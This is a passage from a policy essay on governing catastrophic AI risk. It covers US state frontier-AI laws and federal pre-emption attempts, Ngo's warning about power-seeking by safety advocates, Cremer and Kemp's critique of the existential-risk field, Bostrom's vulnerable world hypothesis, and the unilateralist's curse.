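The bargaining kept the duties to disclose and removed the strongest duties to act. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and a company at that threshold takes in $1 million every 18 hours. But legislators have since restored part of what they gave up. Illinois requires outside safety audits under SB 315, and California passed laws in 2026 for validating AI auditors. Donors made such audits more practical by funding groups like METR, which worked out how to test frontier models before any state required it.

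Without these laws, the leading companies would probably still have published safety frameworks, because most had already promised to. SB 53 adds penalties for breaking the published plan, protection for employees who report dangers, and a duty to tell the state about serious incidents. These provisions matter most at a company that would rather not disclose problems. No one has measured any reduction in risk from these laws.

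### The attempts to override the states

Pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, could remove most of these gains. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strip it out (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republicans sought support for another version that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but that attempt also failed.

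President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his order of 11 December 2025, which told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

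A legal threat may work before any judge rules on it. In 2024, Colorado passed a law mainly about discrimination by automated systems. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law that relies on notices to the public.

Utah shows even more clearly how much depends on authority. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed a bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's, along with published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died. Fiefia had much the same ideas as Wiener, but Fiefia's party, unlike Wiener's, controlled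 the White House. Voters didn't punish him for the bill, and he beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

Congress came closer to a compromise that summer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Later that month, 203 state legislators signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. One clause would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

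After the Democrats' victory in November, Trahan proposed making this ceiling a floor, so that the federal law would replace only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, but that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Even with 56 seats in the next Senate, Democrats would need Republican votes to pass her version.

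Industry argues for a single national rule partly on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, made the more modest argument at a debate in Washington on 1 December that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But the frontier laws in California and New York put their main duties on very large developers, so his argument applies much better to other AI laws.

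Even defenders of state authority want the federal government to handle some AI risks. Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his bill, said at the same debate that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. It wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and states to govern the use of AI in areas they already regulate. If Congress adopted that division without passing strong rules of its own, the states would keep their power over ordinary harms but lose it over the risks that SB 53 was meant to address.

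### What successful cases can't show

Researchers study Nunn–Lugar and the Montreal Protocol because both succeeded. Such cases can show how ideas, money and authority combined, but not how often the same combination fails. Suppose that 100 proposals reach a legislature, 90 of them backed by an expert study. If 9 of those 90 become law, and so does 1 of the 10 without a study, the success rate is 10% either way, and the studies made no visible difference. Someone who looked only at the 10 new laws would see that 9 had a study behind them and could wrongly conclude that studies help proposals pass.

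Failed efforts often had the same advantages as successful ones. Nunn already had a powerful office, knowledgeable staff and years of contact with experts when his bill with Aspin failed. The negotiators who tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention had expert advice and the support of many governments. SB 1047 had the backing of research, donors and a majority in both chambers.

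Success also affects what people remember. Most of the evidence about Nunn–Lugar comes from the senators, Carter, other participants and the foundations that paid for the work. They know the most about what happened, but they have reasons to think their own part mattered. If the bill had failed, few of them would have written about that breakfast, and nobody would have asked a historian which foundation deserved credit.

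To find out how often such efforts succeed, researchers have to choose which ones to study before knowing the results, as Baumgartner's team did with lobbying. They could do this with state AI bills. The trade association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%. Most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and a law can pass without making anyone safer. But researchers could take the frontier AI bills introduced in 2027, record the research, money and officials behind each one, and check several years later which became law and whether companies changed what they did.

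## Does seeking power to reduce risk create new risk?

A study of every frontier AI bill could show how often safety advocates get the results they want, but not whether those results make the world safer. People who seek influence can provoke opponents who would otherwise have ignored them. If they gain that influence, they can also make mistakes that nobody else can correct.

### Ngo's warning to AI safety advocates

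Richard Ngo, then working at OpenAI, wrote about the danger of provoking opponents in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants, try to keep some research secret, and recruit students. Ngo doesn't call this misguided, since nobody gets much done without some power. But he thinks the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, because its members judge actions mainly by their consequences, feel that time is short and that nobody else will act, and concentrate on a like-minded elite.

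Ngo's second claim is that people resist such behaviour. Outsiders can't check anyone's motives, and a person who wanted power for its own sake would offer the same noble reasons. Outsiders therefore often judge a proposal by who would gain power from it, which Ngo considers a useful rule. As examples of resistance, he cites attacks on billionaire philanthropy, newspaper stories that treat AI safety as a conspiracy, and a movement to speed up AI and publish it openly. He says such criticism is often easier to endure than to avoid, but the damage accumulates and makes both sides less willing to listen.

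The campaigns of Carrick Flynn and Alex Bores fit this claim fairly well, since voters seem to have resented outside money from both safety advocates and the AI industry.

Third, he claims that strategies that depend on gaining power will become riskier. People who took AI seriously early may gain great influence, but as others see how much is at stake, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in. The fights over OpenAI's board and the 2026 midterms suggest that this has begun.

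Ngo recommends paying more attention to legitimacy, which means that the people affected by a decision accept someone's right to make it. Advocates could inform the public, or design safeguards that stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He would also care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because the danger will become obvious to sensible people as AI improves. On this view, backing Bores against a rival who also supported New York's AI safety law looks like a poor bet.

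Ngo later added the advice he thought might matter most, which is to stop seeing it as your job to "ensure" that things go well. Someone who tries to ensure this has to control everyone who might spoil the plan. When those people resist, he becomes more worried and seeks more control, which leads to more resistance. Ngo would rather people make contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates.

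### The replies to Ngo

Some readers doubted that AI safety advocates seek power more than other movements do. Environmentalists have tried to reorganise whole economies, and Britain's Fabian Society set out to make the country socialist. Ngo replied that he had compared AI safety with "most" advocacy groups, not all. Nobody has measured the difference, but his warning doesn't depend on it. If outsiders resist any group that gains power quickly, the AI safety community will meet resistance even if it seeks power no more than other movements do.

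Other readers found it odd to hear the warning from an employee of OpenAI, a company seeking far more power than any safety group. Ngo says people already expect companies to seek power, and that this is a big reason people distrust them. But that distrust doesn't stop companies from getting what they want. If safety advocates had stayed out of the 2026 elections, the industry's super PACs would have faced much less opposition. Ngo doesn't tell advocates to withdraw. But informing the public is slow, and a company can train several new models before public opinion changes.

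A subtler reply is that people who ask a government to restrict AI don't put themselves in charge. Ngo answers that most proposed rules would let AI safety people decide which models companies may release. Several of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic come from the small field that called for such oversight, which supports his point. A law could reduce the problem by letting a public body choose the evaluators and giving companies a right of appeal.

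A later reviewer of the post thought that Ngo had underestimated political polarisation. The reviewer believed that any subject voters care about will divide American politics, however politely advocates behave, unless the country changes its electoral system. If so, advocates need public attention to get laws passed but lose one party's support as that attention grows. The evidence so far is mixed. Senators of both parties refused to freeze state AI laws in 2025, but the following year the White House killed a Republican's safety bill in Utah.

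In his talk *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) said that the movement first worked out its ideas, then gathered money and people, and now affects the whole world. He argued that a charity's founders can gamble on a big success because a charity that fails does little harm. People who shape national policy can do enormous harm, so they need to be much surer that their effect is good. His example is environmentalism, which he blames for making climate change worse by blocking nuclear power.

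Ngo also says that people who fear terrorists will use AI to make weapons want central control of it, while people who fear a few officials or companies will use it to rule everyone else want to spread it widely. Each remedy makes the other danger worse. He wants checks and balances as strong as those in a constitution, but admits he doesn't know what they would look like.

Readers raised good objections to the talk. Ngo had used the American economy's faster growth as evidence that regulation holds Europe back, but one reader calculated that population growth explained most of the difference. Others then cited sources that do show a gap in productivity. A second reader pointed out that many on the left already worry about concentrated power, especially in technology companies, though Ngo had associated that fear mainly with Republicans. A third noted that Ngo's appeal to virtue doesn't tell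 people what to do. His account of environmentalism is also one-sided, since the same movement helped clean up air and water. Large political theories are easy to get wrong, which is a reason to have people with different politics check them.

### Who decides for humanity

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the membership of the existential risk field is too narrow for it to advise humanity. Its main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from billionaires. They say its most influential works rest on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three uncommon beliefs. These are that people should be free to become something more than human; that the best outcome has the most total well-being, which makes a larger happy population better; and that effects on the distant future usually matter most. In one survey, fewer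 than a quarter of philosophers favoured any theory that judges actions only by their consequences, and even fewer would accept all three beliefs.

They acknowledge that an unpopular belief may be true, but object that the field builds its beliefs into its definition of existential risk. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably find that absurd. Someone who accepts the definition has a reason to keep developing dangerous technologies, because stopping would also count as a catastrophe.

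Cremer and Kemp also worry about "response risk", the harm that a remedy may do. An official who believes that humanity's survival is at stake could justify almost anything. Governments often use emergencies to take powers that they later keep, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the law helped support years of mass surveillance. The threat of nuclear war gave the US president sole power to launch a nuclear attack.

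They propose several remedies:

- Study the chance of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.
- State the moral and factual assumptions behind each estimate.
- Borrow methods from disaster research, which looks at how societies are vulnerable as well as at what might strike them.
- Recruit people with different backgrounds and beliefs.
- Put policy recommendations before citizens' assemblies, and wait for wider public approval before acting on them.

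One reply is that scholars only advise politicians, who make the decisions. Cremer and Kemp answer that a UN report and a British prime minister have used the field's ideas. Like most of the Future of Humanity Institute's record, those examples show access more than power. But the claim that scholars only advise is weaker for AI, because people from the field founded or staffed companies that make decisions themselves. Another reply is that people can want less risk without holding the three unusual beliefs. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case, for example, counts only ordinary benefits to living Americans.

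Democratic approval is also an imperfect safeguard. Future people can't vote, and a national assembly leaves out foreigners who would share the danger. Frightened majorities sometimes support the Stomp Reflex, as Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act by a wide margin. The bans and moratoriums that Cremer and Kemp want people to consider would also need inspectors and police. Their remedies work better for decisions that allow months of discussion, such as whether to fund a risky kind of research, than in a crisis that lasts a week.

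### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) poses the hardest problem for anyone who distrusts power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the method secret or removed the materials, and different people would have destroyed one city after another.

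The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that nearly everybody condemns.
2. No reliable mechanism solves global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
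3. People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than ten years.

Bostrom considers changing each part of the condition. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and perhaps a catastrophe in itself. Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would help less than one might expect. Suppose it would take between one and 10,000 killers to devastate civilisation, and each tenfold step in that range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely to contain the number required. Halving the number of killers then prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new total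 and the old one. A halving covers 0.3 of a tenfold step, and the range has four steps, so the chance is about 7.5%. Bostrom's own estimate is 5% or 10%.

That leaves policing and global governance. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings, and officers can send police or a drone if someone seems to be preparing an attack. Bostrom estimates that at $140 a person per year this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would need such a system, and there would have to be a way to compel those that refused. The world would also need global governance to stop governments from using a weapon that gave an advantage to whoever struck first.

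People also could not safely wait for proof before starting on the surveillance system, which would take years to build. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but he admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

### Could the remedy become a permanent tyranny?

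A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Tyrannies have often fallen because other countries defeated them, rivals outperformed them or opponents organised in secret. Universal surveillance would make secret opposition very difficult, and a world government would have no outside rivals. Bostrom himself says that such a government, if captured by a harmful ideology, might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

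This danger can outweigh the protection, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a technology that would devastate civilisation, and surveillance would prevent nine in ten such disasters. Surveillance then lowers the chance of devastation by 9 percentage points. But humanity could recover from many events that meet Bostrom's definition. If one in ten of these disasters would be existential, surveillance lowers existential risk by only 0.9 percentage points.

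Now suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody captures the system. The chance of capture over a century is then about 9.5%. If one capture in ten were permanent, the system would add 0.95 percentage points of existential risk, slightly more than it removed. It would still save a huge number of lives on average, so the answer also depends on how much weight one gives to people alive now.

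Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it, and so that officials see only what they need. This would help only if those bodies stayed independent, and anyone who wanted to capture the system would try to capture them too. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one built in a panic. That resembles the argument for founding a safety-minded AI company and has the same weakness, because the people who start the project can't guarantee who will run it later.

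Cremer and Kemp find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the powerful states and technology companies that control surveillance also create many of the dangers. They overstate Bostrom's position when they call surveillance his "preferred solution", since he explicitly declines to weigh its benefits against its costs. But an aspiring dictator could quote his list of policy implications without that caveat.

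In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a comment on an earlier version of the hypothesis, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right, the benefit in the invented example is smaller, but the risk of tyranny is the same.

The hypothesis gives a better reason for narrow controls. Bostrom mentions background checks for staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures wouldn't stop every black-ball technology, but they address a danger that already exists and give the government little power over ordinary life. If they failed, people would still be free to repeal them.

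### The unilateralist's curse

Even people with good motives can do more harm by acting alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a general formula for the problem described earlier with ten laboratories and a virus. If each of *N* independent actors has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

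1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each actor independently has a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 65% with ten actors, as found earlier, and 88% with twenty. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates a prize's value often wins the auction.

Letting any one person veto a measure causes the opposite problem. If ten people must all approve a good measure and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the measure fails about 65% of the time. The table applies the same error rate to different voting rules.

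| Approvals needed, out of ten | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 26% | Almost zero |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 65% |

Requiring one other person's agreement removes more than half the danger, and requiring a majority removes far more. But these figures assume that people make mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same argument, and it has a 10% chance of being wrong, the harmful act goes ahead 10% of the time under every rule in the table. A vote among people who think alike is therefore a poor safeguard, which is a strong reason to recruit people who disagree, as Cremer and Kemp suggest.

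Publishing an idea fits the model best, because a single person can do it and it can't be reversed. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might be used to make a bomb, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build one and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his coauthors say this triggered Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. In 1979 an American magazine worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, although every government thought to know the secret had kept it.

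Founding an AI company fits the model less well. In the model, an act has the same value whoever does it, and everyone wants only the common good. But the founders of a safety-minded company believe it matters a great deal who builds AI, and they may become very rich. Still, if nine careful people have considered founding such a company and decided it would do more harm than good, the tenth should take their refusal as evidence against founding it.

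Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone in this position to imagine being the most optimistic person in the group and ask whether the act still looks good. In one version of their model, initiatives are as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and errors in judging them are as large as the real differences between them. If only one person could act, she should do so whenever her estimate of the initiative's value is above zero, but if four people could act, each should do so only if her estimate is at least a full standard deviation above zero.

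State authority can prevent good actions or allow bad ones. In the United States, a good federal law can fail because several institutions have the power to block it. But if any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, one government could change the climate for everybody even after the other nineteen had decided against it.

Deferring to a group has drawbacks too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support their principle. Dissidents and inventors have often done good by ignoring the majority. This objection is fair when mistakes are reversible, because a failed experiment does little harm and a successful one may benefit everyone. It is much weaker for a deadly virus or a permanent world government, where one mistake could outweigh all the good that earlier dissidents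 and inventors did.

### Who can stop each strategy

Politicians face the clearest checks. Voters can remove them, courts can overrule them, and the next government can reverse their decisions, as Donald Trump did when he revoked President Biden's order on AI. But foreigners affected by a decision can't use these checks, which also work badly in emergencies. A plan to gain authority is much safer if it leaves elections, courts and rival governments in place. Bostrom observes that his hypothesis alone wouldn't rule out a dominant superpower imposing safety on everyone else, so legitimacy has to be a separate requirement.

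Hardly anyone can stop a donor from funding a lawful project that does harm. Other donors can fund critics, but only if they learn about the project and have enough money. A company's board, shareholders, staff and regulators can restrain it, but OpenAI's staff and investors overruled its board in 2023, and shareholders rarely object to profitable risks. Most people who would suffer from an AI disaster have no vote in the company that would cause it. Outside evaluators can warn them, and a law could let an official stop a training run.

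A researcher can't force anyone to act on an idea, so a mistaken argument usually does harm only if someone else adopts it. That gives critics time to find the mistake. But nobody can take back dangerous information once it is published, and a persuasive book can inspire many people its author has never met. A scenario or game has a similar influence if officials remember its plot and forget its assumptions.

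Institutions are the hardest to judge because people build them to resist change. A treaty can keep a bad rule in force as long as a good one, even after the people who wrote it have died. Forethought proposes that major treaties expire unless governments renew them. This would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would also give each government a regular chance to leave a treaty that works. Expiry therefore suits untested rules and rules that give someone unusual power, such as permission to monitor private homes. A ban on biological weapons gives nobody comparable power, so there is less reason for it to expire.
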